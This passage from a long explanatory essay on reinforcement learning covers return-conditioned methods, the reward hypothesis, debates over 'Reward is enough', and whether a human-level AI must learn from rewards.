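In this example it does, but only because no gamble returns exactly 1.8. If the gamble gave a reward of 2 instead of 5, with the same probability, a request for 1.8 would match 100 safe episodes and 30 lucky ones, and the agent would gamble in 23% of episodes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) includes a test of this kind. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the recorded episodes with a reward of 1 used the second action, so an agent that asks for 1 averages −0.17. More data would not help, because the proportions in the data are already right.

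Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no request works. One action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the recorded agent chose the better action in only 10% of episodes. (The 10% is an example value for their general probability ε.) Successful uses of each action make up 9% of all episodes, so a network asked for success gives each action a probability of one half. It succeeds 50% of the time, when always choosing the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

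They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average return falls below the requested one by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε is now the largest chance that a step has anything other than its usual outcome, α is the fraction of the data with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If ε is zero and the data contain the requested return, there is no shortfall. Recovering the best policy therefore requires a nearly deterministic environment and a user who knows which return to request.

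Networks conditioned on returns have another weakness, which doesn't depend on luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that such methods can't in general "stitch" good parts of different episodes together, even with unlimited data. Suppose that in every recorded episode from A, the agent either takes or waits and then gambles, while in some other episodes it starts in B and plays safe. Q-learning would learn that B is worth 2, and then that waiting is worth 1.8. A network conditioned on returns would have no episode from A with a return of 1.8 to learn from.

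Chen and colleagues nevertheless had good results. Trained on 1% of a large set of recorded Atari games, the Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL, a strong value-based method, on three of four games. On the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 and CQL scored 104, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. Paster and colleagues point out that most such benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem. In their own gambling test, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 out of a possible 1, while CQL scored 1. But the Decision Transformer did better in Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, scoring 0.8 to CQL's 0.61.

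Environments with random outcomes are difficult for upside-down reinforcement learning, as its inventors knew. Srivastava and colleagues warn that their way of choosing commands does not suit every such environment. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022), which Jürgen Schmidhuber co-authored, disproves convergence to the best policy for a wide class of them. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) studies which environments do allow these methods to find the best policy.

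A natural repair is to ask for an average return instead of a single result. Paster and colleagues group episodes in a way that ignores lucky outcomes, and replace each episode's return with its group's average. In the two-decision problem, the groups would be the three policies, with averages of 1, 1.8 and 1.35, so asking for the highest average would give the best policy. Their agent scored 0.99 on Connect Four. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, had already suggested stating commands in terms of expected reward, and using dynamic programming to estimate it when the next state depends on chance. He acknowledged that this borrows central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. So when the world is unpredictable, a method that was attractive because it needed no value function ends up needing something very like one.

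### Learning from successes without being misled

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses another remedy, which is to copy successful episodes but define success so that averages still count. In the example, we could call each episode a success with probability proportional to its return. An episode worth 4.5 always succeeds, one worth 1.8 succeeds 40% of the time, and one worth 1 succeeds about 22% of the time. An agent that copies the successes waits in 61% of episodes, and when it reaches B it plays safe 57% of the time. Its average return rises from 1.29 to 1.37.

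This is a small gain, but Russo proves that such a step never makes the policy worse, as long as the agent copies the successes exactly. If the agent collects new episodes and repeats the step ten times, it waits and plays safe in 94% of episodes and averages 1.77. The method's weakness is that it learns slowly. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one step from an even split closes just 1% of the gap to the best policy, because successful attempts contain almost the same mix of actions as failed ones.

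Setting a threshold for success speeds up improvement but carries some risk. If every return above 1 counts as a success, a single step takes the agent to an average return of 1.70. If only returns above 1.8 count, the agent becomes the gambler again. Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options, where moderately high thresholds helped but very high ones favoured options with volatile results and poor averages.

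He also proves that copying successes and following a policy gradient can be the same procedure. If the agent makes only one small adjustment towards its successful episodes before it collects new ones, that adjustment is the same as the policy-gradient update except for the size of the step. If it makes many adjustments on the same episodes, the two methods differ. Developers of language models often take this approach when they fine-tune a model on its own successful answers. The boundary between supervised learning and reinforcement learning is therefore hard to draw exactly.

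### Copying an expert, or writing the rule

An agent can also learn the best policy without any rewards. If it is trained by supervised learning on recordings of an expert who waits in A and plays safe in B, it will learn to do the same, without needing to find out that playing safe gives a reward of 2. But it also can't tell whether the policy it copies is a bad one. If it is trained on recordings of the coin-tossing agent instead, it will get that agent's average of 1.29.

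Using rewards to decide whom to copy turns this method into the previous one. Chen and colleagues tested agents that copied only the best-scoring 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, and found that they could match or beat other methods when data were plentiful. But finding the best percentage requires trying out the resulting policies, which is again trial and error. In the two-decision example, copying the top 7.5% of episodes means copying the 30 lucky gamblers.

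Finally, a programmer can write the rule "in A, wait; in B, play safe" by hand. This takes a minute and involves no learning. The agent is as good as any of the others if the programmer knew the right action in each state.

### Two ways of sorting the methods

One way to sort the methods is by which of Silver's three building blocks (value function, policy and model) they represent. In *What is Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, a clip from the AI Podcast's 2020 interview with Silver, Fridman asked whether these choices were fundamental differences or just details. Silver thought they were fundamental because they determine whether the system has to learn to predict well, as with a value function or a model, or to perform well, as with a policy. He described deep reinforcement learning as the family of methods that use neural networks to represent any of these parts.

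Dynamic programming uses a model and a value function. Q-learning needs only the value function, since its policy is to pick the action with the highest estimate, and Dyna adds a learned model. Policy gradients, evolutionary search, copying an expert and writing a rule all use only a policy. Silver's three choices don't tell these four apart, even though policy gradients learn from the agent's own rewards and a written rule comes from a programmer. He didn't need to separate them because he was describing systems that learn in order to maximise reward, but the distinction is needed to decide whether a human-level AI must use reinforcement learning.

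Kaelbling and colleagues divide the methods into two strategies. The first searches the space of behaviours for one that performs well, as genetic algorithms do. The second estimates how useful each action is in each state, as dynamic programming and Q-learning do. Their 1996 survey deals almost entirely with the second because it exploits the special structure of reinforcement learning problems, but they thought it was not yet clear which strategy was better in which circumstances. Policy gradient methods search through behaviours, and many later systems combine them with a value function. Copying an expert fits neither strategy, because someone else has already done the searching or estimating.

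### Three readings of "reinforcement learning method"

What separates the methods, for the question of whether reinforcement learning is necessary, is how they use rewards. "Reinforcement learning method" can then mean at least three things:

- On the *narrow* reading, it is a method that updates a value function or follows a policy gradient using the rewards that come from its actions.
- On the *middle* reading, it is any method that learns from evaluated trials, which means that some agent acted, a reward or score followed, and the learner used it to improve behaviour.
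- On the *wide* reading, it is anything that solves the reinforcement learning problem.

The definition in the opening section corresponds to the middle reading. It was narrow only by comparison with the wide one.

| Method | What the agent learns from | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming from a known model | nothing, it calculates | no | no | yes |
| Q-learning | the reward after each action | yes | yes | yes |
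| Policy gradient | the return of each episode | yes | yes | yes |
| Search over whole policies | the score of each policy | no | yes | yes |
| Supervised learning conditioned on return | recorded episodes and their returns | no | yes | yes, with a suitable request |
| Copying an expert | the expert's actions | no | no | yes, if the expert is good |
| Writing the rule by hand | nothing | no | no | yes |

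A few of these entries are debatable. Dynamic programming becomes a "yes" under the middle reading if the agent has to learn the model, including the rewards, from its own trials. AIXI is also a "yes" under that reading, because it plans with predictions that it revises after every reward. Supervised learning conditioned on return is the hardest to place, because another agent may have run the trials and because Russo showed that one version of it is identical to a policy gradient. If the agent must run its own trials, a Decision Transformer that trains only on recordings is excluded, but the upside-down agents of Srivastava and colleagues are included because they collect new episodes as they improve.

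As the table shows, whether this small problem requires reinforcement learning depends on how the term is read. It does on the wide reading, though only trivially, and doesn't on the narrow one, since five methods solve it without the updates in question. The middle reading is more interesting because the three methods that fall outside it all depend on knowledge from elsewhere. Dynamic programming needs a correct model, copying needs an expert, and a hand-written rule needs a programmer who has worked out the answer. Such knowledge is easy to supply for a problem with two decisions. It is much harder to say whether anyone could supply enough of it for a human-level AI, and the expert or programmer may have learned it by trial and error.

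### The finished behaviour does not reveal the method

Each of the seven methods can produce an agent that waits in A and plays safe in B. Someone who watched a thousand episodes from each finished agent would see the same two actions and the same return of 1.8 every time. They could not tell which method produced an agent, whether Q-learning or a line of code, without knowing the agent's history.

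The agents all end up behaving in the same way, but they collect different total rewards over their lifetimes. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a measure of this difference called *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it has to learn instead of behaving optimally from the start. In the example, an agent loses 0.8 on each trial of taking and an average of 0.45 on each trial of gambling. A Q-learning agent has to lose some reward this way to explore both options, while an agent with the rule written in loses none.

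Agents that perform similarly can also start to perform differently when their environment changes. In one of Sutton's maze experiments, three Dyna agents each learned a short route to the goal, and after 1,000 steps he blocked it and opened a longer one. Two of the agents found the new route after about 800 more steps, but the third received almost no reward after the change. In another maze, he opened a shortcut without closing the old route, and only the agent with a bonus for trying neglected actions found it.

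We can use this test to find out whether an agent is still learning, but not how it acquired the behaviour it started with. Suppose the safe payoff in B drops from 2 to 1, so that waiting and gambling, with a return of 1.35, becomes the best policy. A Q-learning agent that still explores and updates its estimates can discover this. If its designers have switched off its learning, it will keep playing safe for a return of 0.9, as will the agent with the hand-written rule.

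## Can intelligence be stated as maximising reward?

In the two-decision problem, someone had already decided that playing safe was worth 2 and taking was worth 1. Silver first claims that we could assign values in a similar way for intelligence as a whole, so that being intelligent amounts to collecting reward. His second claim, that a human-level AI would be a solution to the reinforcement learning problem, depends on the first. Both depend on which goals a reward can express and on whether the first claim could be false.

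The best-known version of the idea is Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine it with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal is a reward to maximise, then anyone who solves the reinforcement learning problem has solved AI. They add that the reverse may also hold, because a system that could achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly. This is close to Silver's second step. The word "implicitly" is important because a system can behave as a reward maximiser would even if nobody ever gave it a reward.

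### What "Reward is enough" claims

The year after Silver's interview, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed the bolder idea that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Sutton was a co-author, but the proposal differs from his reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. *Reward is enough* is about which abilities appear when an agent pursues a single goal.

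The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To stay fed in a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs the social intelligence to bluff about its hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict future mess from what people say and encourage young children to make less of it. The squirrel develops memory and the robot develops language, without being rewarded for either directly, because the reward is hard to get without them.

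Silver and colleagues think that the choice of reward may matter little. An agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually invent machines or found a company. They also favour explaining abilities by the reward they help to earn, because this tells us why an animal has them. Knowing that crocodiles eat squirrels, for example, helps us understand why a squirrel can tell crocodiles from logs.

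This is a claim about what intelligence is, and Silver and colleagues call it "agnostic to the nature of the agent", which might use algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. They make a separate conjecture about how to build such an agent: powerful agents that learn by trial and error in rich environments will in practice develop general intelligence. They don't guarantee how quickly such agents would learn, but suggest that these agents may be the only feasible solutions in environments as complex as the natural world. A reader can accept the claim and reject the conjecture. The claim is consistent with the open mind that Silver recommended in 2020, while the conjecture goes some way towards answering whether human-level AI must use reinforcement learning.

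### When does a goal reduce to a reward?

Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Because the agent can't fully control what happens, the preferences must also rank lotteries, which give each history some probability. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

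- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

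Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, which gives every history a number such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. It is then easy to define a reward. At each step, let the reward be the change in utility:

r = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final utility minus the initial utility. Maximising expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

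The drawback is that this reward can depend on everything that has happened since the start, which an agent with limited memory may be unable to keep track of. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition for rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action. Suppose one evening ends in a concert and another in a visit to the dentist, and we put the same hour's wait in front of both. The condition requires that the wait multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and that the same wait have the same factor whatever follows it. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when utility has the form

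u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is a step and h is the history that follows it. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

People do state goals that break these conditions. For example, a company might tell its driverless taxi to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above.

| Option | Earnings | Safety score |
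|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | 20 | −1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 |

Driving carefully is better than speeding, because speeding breaks the safety rule. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin and stays parked on heads. If it speeds on tails, it earns 10 on average and its average safety score is exactly 0, so it obeys the rule. If it drives carefully on tails, it earns only 5 on average. Speeding is now the better choice, which violates independence, so no reward expresses this goal. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind.

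This may be a fault in the goal. A passenger who gets tails is in a speeding taxi, and the fact that it might have stayed parked doesn't make them safer. If the company put a price on danger instead, its goal would satisfy independence. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the theory too. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is fair, but it means their theorem covers only goals that someone can state consistently. A human-level AI would need to match what people can achieve, presumably without having to copy their inconsistencies.

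### Matching socks

Rewards are more limited when they depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that such rewards can't express every task, even in very small environments.

An agent puts a sock on its left foot and then one on its right. Each foot is a state, which the agent visits once whatever it does. In each state it chooses a red or blue sock, and the goal is for the socks to match. We look for four rewards, L(red), L(blue), R(red) and R(blue), that make both matching pairs optimal and the mismatched pairs worse.

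1. If the red pair is optimal, changing the left sock to blue can't increase the return, so L(red) ≥ L(blue).
2. If the blue pair is optimal, changing its left sock to red can't increase the return either, so L(blue) ≥ L(red).
3. Therefore L(red) = L(blue), and the same argument for the right foot gives R(red) = R(blue).
4. Colour then makes no difference to the return on either foot, so the mismatched pairs are optimal too.

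Even if one matching pair can score higher than the other, the two matching pairs can't both score higher than both mismatched ones. The returns of the matching pairs add up to L(red) + L(blue) + R(red) + R(blue), and so do the returns of the mismatched pairs. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both right-foot rewards by the same factor.

The paper's example is the reverse of this one and requires the agent to choose each action exactly once. Abel and colleagues also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. To measure how common the problem is, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

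Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state at the right foot includes the colour on the left foot, there are two right-foot states instead of one, and we can give a reward of 1 for choosing red after red or blue after blue, and 0 for everything else. But a goal that depends on 20 choices between two actions might need a separate state for each of about a million sequences, and Abel and colleagues doubt that agents could learn well from rewards that depend on whole histories.

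The fifth condition explains why memory is necessary. A red right sock is better than a blue one after a red left sock, but worse after a blue left sock. Multiplying the difference in value by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink it but never reverse it. This limit does not undermine Silver's first step, because "Reward is enough" allows the environment's response, which includes the reward, to depend on the whole history. It matters more for engineers, who may choose states that leave out something the goal depends on.

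### Several goals at once

People and animals seem to want many things, and it is odd to suppose that one number could represent them all. *Reward is enough* says that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighting restricts which solutions an agent can find, and argue that an agent should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective.

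For example, suppose a robot can choose among three plans that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and tidiness. If speed has weight w and tidiness has weight 1 − w, their weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the robot never chooses the third plan. But someone who strongly wants to avoid a zero on either measure would choose it.

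This shows that a weighted sum is too restrictive, but a single reward can combine the scores in other ways. If the robot's reward at the end of the job is the lower of its two scores, it will choose (4, 4). It needs enough memory to keep both scores until the job ends, as with the socks.

When outcomes are uncertain, no single real-valued reward can express a strict order of priority. Suppose an agent puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. It would refuse any gain in speed that added even a tiny risk, so no gamble would be exactly as good as the safe option. This violates continuity, which a single real-valued reward requires. Multi-objective researchers sometimes give up continuity for this reason.

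Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if evolution optimises only reproductive success, the animals it produces pursue food, water, sex and company, and avoid pain. The brain may put these on something like a common scale, but their weights change, since food matters more to a hungry animal. A single reward can allow for this if it depends on how hungry the animal is. Their stronger argument is that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total reward has to learn again.

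They concede that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under evolution, but think it more practical to build them in from the start. They also consider a single reward dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes everything. These are good reasons for engineers to use several rewards, but they don't rule out describing the resulting agent as maximising a single one.

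### Infinite stakes

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that real-number rewards are unsuitable for some tasks that a human-level AI could attempt, because the real numbers have the *Archimedean property*: if you keep adding the same positive amount, however small, you eventually pass any given number. A surgical robot, for example, might be able to make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means a difference of at least 1, the penalties for these mistakes grow without limit and eventually exceed any finite penalty for death.

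Alexander also gives a mathematical case, because readers may doubt that surgery is like this. The case starts with ordinary arithmetic and repeatedly adds the statement that the current theory is consistent. Each theory in the series is stronger than the one before, and a theory that proves all of them consistent together is stronger than the whole series. An agent rewarded for the strength of its theories would need rewards with the same structure.

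Replacing an infinite reward with a very large finite one can make the wrong choice more rewarding. Alexander shows this with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on other presses. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, the blue button is better for a long time. But after press 1,048,576, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more than a million in that time, so the agent does better by choosing red, the wrong button. We could increase the blue button's rewards to keep up, but Alexander objects that this builds the right answer into the reward, which we can do only because we already understand the buttons.

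The mathematics is correct, but human-level intelligence probably doesn't need such rewards. People cross busy roads to buy milk, so they don't seem to treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. An agent can also attempt a task when its reward doesn't reflect the exact value of every possible outcome. Mathematicians, for example, study ever stronger theories for a salary. Alexander himself suggests either telling the agent which of two outcomes is better, instead of giving it numbers, or using number systems that include infinite quantities. Both would change the form of the reward but leave the rest of the reinforcement learning problem much the same.

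### Two rival definitions

Other researchers don't start from reward at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over a range of tasks, and its core is roughly

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

for a given level of skill. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task departs from what the system has already practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge that it had at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. If two systems end up equally good at a new puzzle, one after three examples and the other after three million, the first is far more intelligent.

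Reward and Chollet's measure give different results on the two-decision problem. A hand-written rule and a trained Q-learning agent both earn a return of 1.8, so judged by reward they are equally good solutions. On Chollet's measure, the rule gets no credit, because its programmer supplied the whole answer. Chollet thinks a high score on a fixed task can show how much the system's designers knew or how much data they had, rather than how intelligent the system is.

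Part of this idea fits into the reinforcement learning problem. If an environment keeps presenting new tasks, and rewards count from the first attempt, efficient learners collect more reward over their lifetimes. But unlike the return, Chollet's measure subtracts what an agent knew at the start. This prior knowledge is hard to estimate in practice, because we have to know how much of it bears on the task. Neither definition specifies a learning algorithm, and for a human-level AI, the choice between them depends on whether we care about what the system can do or how it gained that ability.

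*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces reward with prediction. An organism has a model of what it expects to observe, including the conditions in which it survives. It acts and revises its beliefs to keep a quantity called *free energy* low. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. If an animal's model gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.99 and being cold a probability of 0.01, the surprises are about 0.01 and 4.6, so the animal looks for warmth to avoid the larger surprise.

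When it plans, the agent estimates the free energy of each possible course of action. In one common form, it prefers actions that it expects to lead to the observations it favours, and actions from which it expects to learn about the world. It may therefore look around before it moves, even if no one has added an exploration bonus. Critics have asked why such an agent wouldn't shut itself in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The usual reply is that an animal with a model like ours expects food and company, so it would soon find the dark room very surprising.

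Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise doesn't give an intelligence that we can direct towards many different goals. But a designer can put a goal into the model by choosing which observations the agent expects, as in the reply about the dark room. We can then call the logarithm of each favoured probability a reward, which gives −0.01 for normal temperature and −4.6 for being cold. The value of information can also be a reward if we let it depend on how much the agent's beliefs change. Active inference would still be a different theory of how brains work, with its own account of perception, but its description of what agents try to do can be restated quite easily in terms of reward.

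### Does the claim rule anything out?

It is somewhat worrying that this translation is so easy. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that "Reward is enough" is circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures that ability by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also repeats Noam Chomsky's complaint about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner must assume that something about the painting had led to a reward for saying so, but he would have assumed the same if the person had said "crooked".

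Every policy is optimal for some reward. If a policy π always picks a definite action, we can set the reward to 1 whenever the agent does what π would do, and 0 otherwise. No agent can earn more than 1 per step, and π earns 1 at every step, so π is optimal. This works for a chess champion and also for a doorstop, whose policy is to stay where it is. An agent that acts at random is optimal too if every action earns the same reward.

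The construction is consistent with the result about socks. A reward can always pick out one particular behaviour, such as wearing red on both feet. The difficulty with the socks was finding a reward that accepts two behaviours without also accepting mixtures of them. But the construction means that "it solves some reinforcement learning problem" is true of everything, so if Silver's second step means only that, we learn nothing from it about human-level AI.

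Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that we can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it, but say that their hypothesis is much stronger. To test it, we would have to first fix a reward for some practical goal that isn't defined in terms of intelligence, then find out whether maximising that reward requires perception, memory, language and other abilities. The hypothesis could be false. For example, a squirrel could maximise satiation without much intelligence if nuts fell into its mouth. Real squirrels manage without language, so a defender of the hypothesis has to say that a better maximiser living in the same wood as them would find a use for it. That is plausible, but watching real squirrels can't provide evidence for it because it is a claim about an ideal squirrel.

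It also helps if the reward is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. The reward that makes π optimal has to contain a complete description of π, so it can't predict anything we didn't already know. "Squirrels act to stay fed" is short, and it predicts that a squirrel whose store is empty will look for food elsewhere. Roitblat is right that a reward invented after the fact explains nothing, but if a biologist states the reward before watching the squirrel, the squirrel's behaviour can show that the biologist was wrong.

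The claim also gains content if it requires success in many environments whose rewards are fixed in advance, as the Legg–Hutter measure does. A doorstop does badly on such a test, even though it perfectly solves a problem designed to fit it.

Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks in what sense people are reinforcement learning agents. A person could sit in a room and choose actions in response to observations and rewards on a screen. Few would deny this, but it implies only that a human-level AI should be able to do the same. A much stronger idea is that life itself is such an environment, with pleasure and pain as the rewards. The conjecture that good enough reinforcement learning agents would be intelligent would then be trivially true, but Alexander thinks that seeing life this way is an approximation at best, like treating the universe as Newtonian. For example,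 it isn't clear when the punishment for touching a hot stove arrives, since the signal takes time to travel from the finger to the brain. He also asks whether any environment could reward agents for designing reinforcement learning agents, a test that "Reward is enough" leaves out. People can design such agents, so if no environment could reward this, reward would not be enough for everything people can do.

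Silver's second step can therefore be substantial if we choose the problem in advance. Suppose we list the intellectual tasks that people do, decide how to score each one, and call a system human-level if it matches people's scores on most of them. That system would solve a reinforcement learning problem well, and we would have specified the problem without knowing how the system worked. This is enough for Silver's argument, though it follows largely from how we defined "human-level". Roitblat also objects that AlphaZero, Silver's program for Go and chess, relied on people to supply the rules and a search procedure. This counts against the conjecture about how to build intelligence, but not against the statement of the problem, which does not specify where an agent's knowledge comes from.

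### Is predicting the next word a goal?

These distinctions help clarify a 2025 dispute about whether large language models have goals. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what people who work on these models are missing. Sutton said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that the models don't have one. Patel replied that their goal is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sutton said this isn't a goal because it "doesn't change the world."

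Next-token prediction is easy to state as a reinforcement learning problem. The text so far is the observation. The model's action is to give a probability to every possible next token, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. This reward has to be chosen with some care. Suppose that after "she poured the", the next word is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. If the model had to name one word and earned 1 for being right, it would do best to say "tea" every time, which scores 0.6 on average. Saying "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time would score only 0.52. With the logarithmic reward, the model does best by giving "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, which is what pretraining aims for.

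Unlike the doorstop's problem, this one is not trivial. Its reward is fixed in advance and is the same for every text, and most systems would do very badly at the problem. If a goal requires only this, Patel is right.

Sutton objects that the model's predictions don't change which tokens come next. The text has already been written, so each prediction affects only the reward at that step. Maximising the return then splits into separate one-step problems, and the model has no reason to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. Patel accepted that prediction is not a goal about the external world, and he later compared early training to "very short-horizon RL". The formal definition allows environments that the agent's actions don't affect, so prediction qualifies as an extreme case. Sutton, however, follows McCarthy and reserves "goal" for something the agent can bring about. Sutton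 and Patel largely agree about what happens in pretraining, and their disagreement is partly about what "goal" means.

Once people use the trained model, its own tokens become part of the text it reads and can influence what a person writes back. But there is no longer a correct next token to compare them with, and Sutton complained that nothing in this setup defines the right thing to say. So the model loses its reward once it can influence what it reads. Alexander notes that a trained model published on its own often can't receive rewards at all, even if reinforcement learning produced it.

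Patel then said that models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people had in some way given these systems that goal. He thought mathematics was a special case, because it is more like planning than like learning how the physical world responds. But he had accepted that a language model can be given a goal, so the remaining disagreement is over whether pretraining alone provides one.

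Silver and colleagues argue that prediction alone can't produce intelligence, because it offers no principle for choosing actions. That is true of prediction in general, but much of the text that models learn from records what people did in pursuit of goals. A network that accurately predicts a strong chess player's next move can play strong chess by making the moves it predicts, even if it was never rewarded for winning.

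## Must a human-level system use reinforcement learning? Arguments from principle

The claim that a human-level AI must use reinforcement learning can mean at least four things. Each has its own test, and a system can pass one and fail the others. In the list below, "reinforcement learning" means learning from evaluated trials, the middle reading.

- *It learned that way in training.* The test is to read the training record and see whether rewards for the system's own actions changed how it behaves. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, passes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe how it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.
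- *It goes on learning that way in use.* The test is to change which actions earn reward and see whether the behaviour follows. A Q-learning agent that still explores passes. Most current AI systems don't keep improving as they work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a language model that starts a second conversation with no recollection of what the user explained in the first.
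- *It contains characteristic parts*, such as a value function. The test is to find a quantity inside the system that tracks expected return, alter it, and see whether the choices change to match. The chess computer Deep Blue passes, because it chose moves by searching for positions that scored well on a formula, though its engineers wrote most of that formula themselves.
- *It copies something that learned that way.* The test is to trace the training data to its source and ask whether the source got its skill from rewards. A network that learns to predict AlphaProof's next step would pass.

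The agents from the two-decision problem show how these come apart.

| Agent | Learned that way in training | Still learns that way | Has a value function | Copies a learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same agent with learning switched off | yes | no | yes | no |
| Network that imitates its choices | no | no | not necessarily | yes |
| Dynamic programming from a known model | no | no | yes | no |
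| Hand-written rule | no | no | no | no |

Copying is an easy condition to meet. If people learn partly from reward (see *What animals and people show*), then every network that learns from human writing copies something that learned from reward. Learning in use is a much more demanding condition, and many of the arguments that reinforcement learning is necessary are about this condition.

### A table of answers

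In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations. The machine learns nothing, yet a judge who sees only its replies can't tell it from a person. A table with an action for every possible history could likewise copy a human-level system, as Leike and Hutter's table copies AIXI. Human-level behaviour therefore doesn't logically require reinforcement learning.

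The table can even seem to learn. In the two-decision problem, one entry could make the agent start gambling after a long run of safe plays that paid 1 instead of 2. An observer who changed the payoffs would see the agent adapt, so the table would pass the test for learning in use. The observer would have to inspect the table to find that its entries had not changed.

Nobody could build such a table, because it would need impossibly many entries, as AIXI's table does. But anyone who makes this objection has given up the idea that intelligence requires reinforcement learning by definition, and is instead making a claim about what engineers can build with limited memory and time. The objection also applies only to storing every answer separately. A shorter program might behave in the same way, and somebody might arrive at it without using rewards.

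Silver thinks people can't write such a program by hand. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that a system becomes more brittle as programmers add more knowledge to it. His evidence was the Go programs of the 1990s, which combined many specialised parts, some containing a lot of human knowledge about openings and patterns. In 2000, when a million-dollar prize for beating a professional expired, the strongest of these programs lost to a nine-year-old despite getting nine free moves.

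That is good evidence that a strong Go player has to learn, but not that it has to learn from rewards. Silver also recalled the AlphaGo project's first paper, in which a neural network reached master level without any search. That network learned by predicting the moves of human experts.

### The copy and its teacher

Distillation is a more practical counterexample. Suppose engineers train one human-level system by reinforcement learning and then train a second to predict its outputs. If the second predicts them well enough, it is human-level too, although it has never tried an action and received a reward for it. The section *What current AI systems show* covers how well this works.

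Someone who thinks reinforcement learning is necessary can fairly reply that the copy's skill came from its teacher's trial and error. A network that copies a Q-learning agent avoids risky moves because the agent tried them and lost. If the agent had never tried anything, it would have had no skill to copy.

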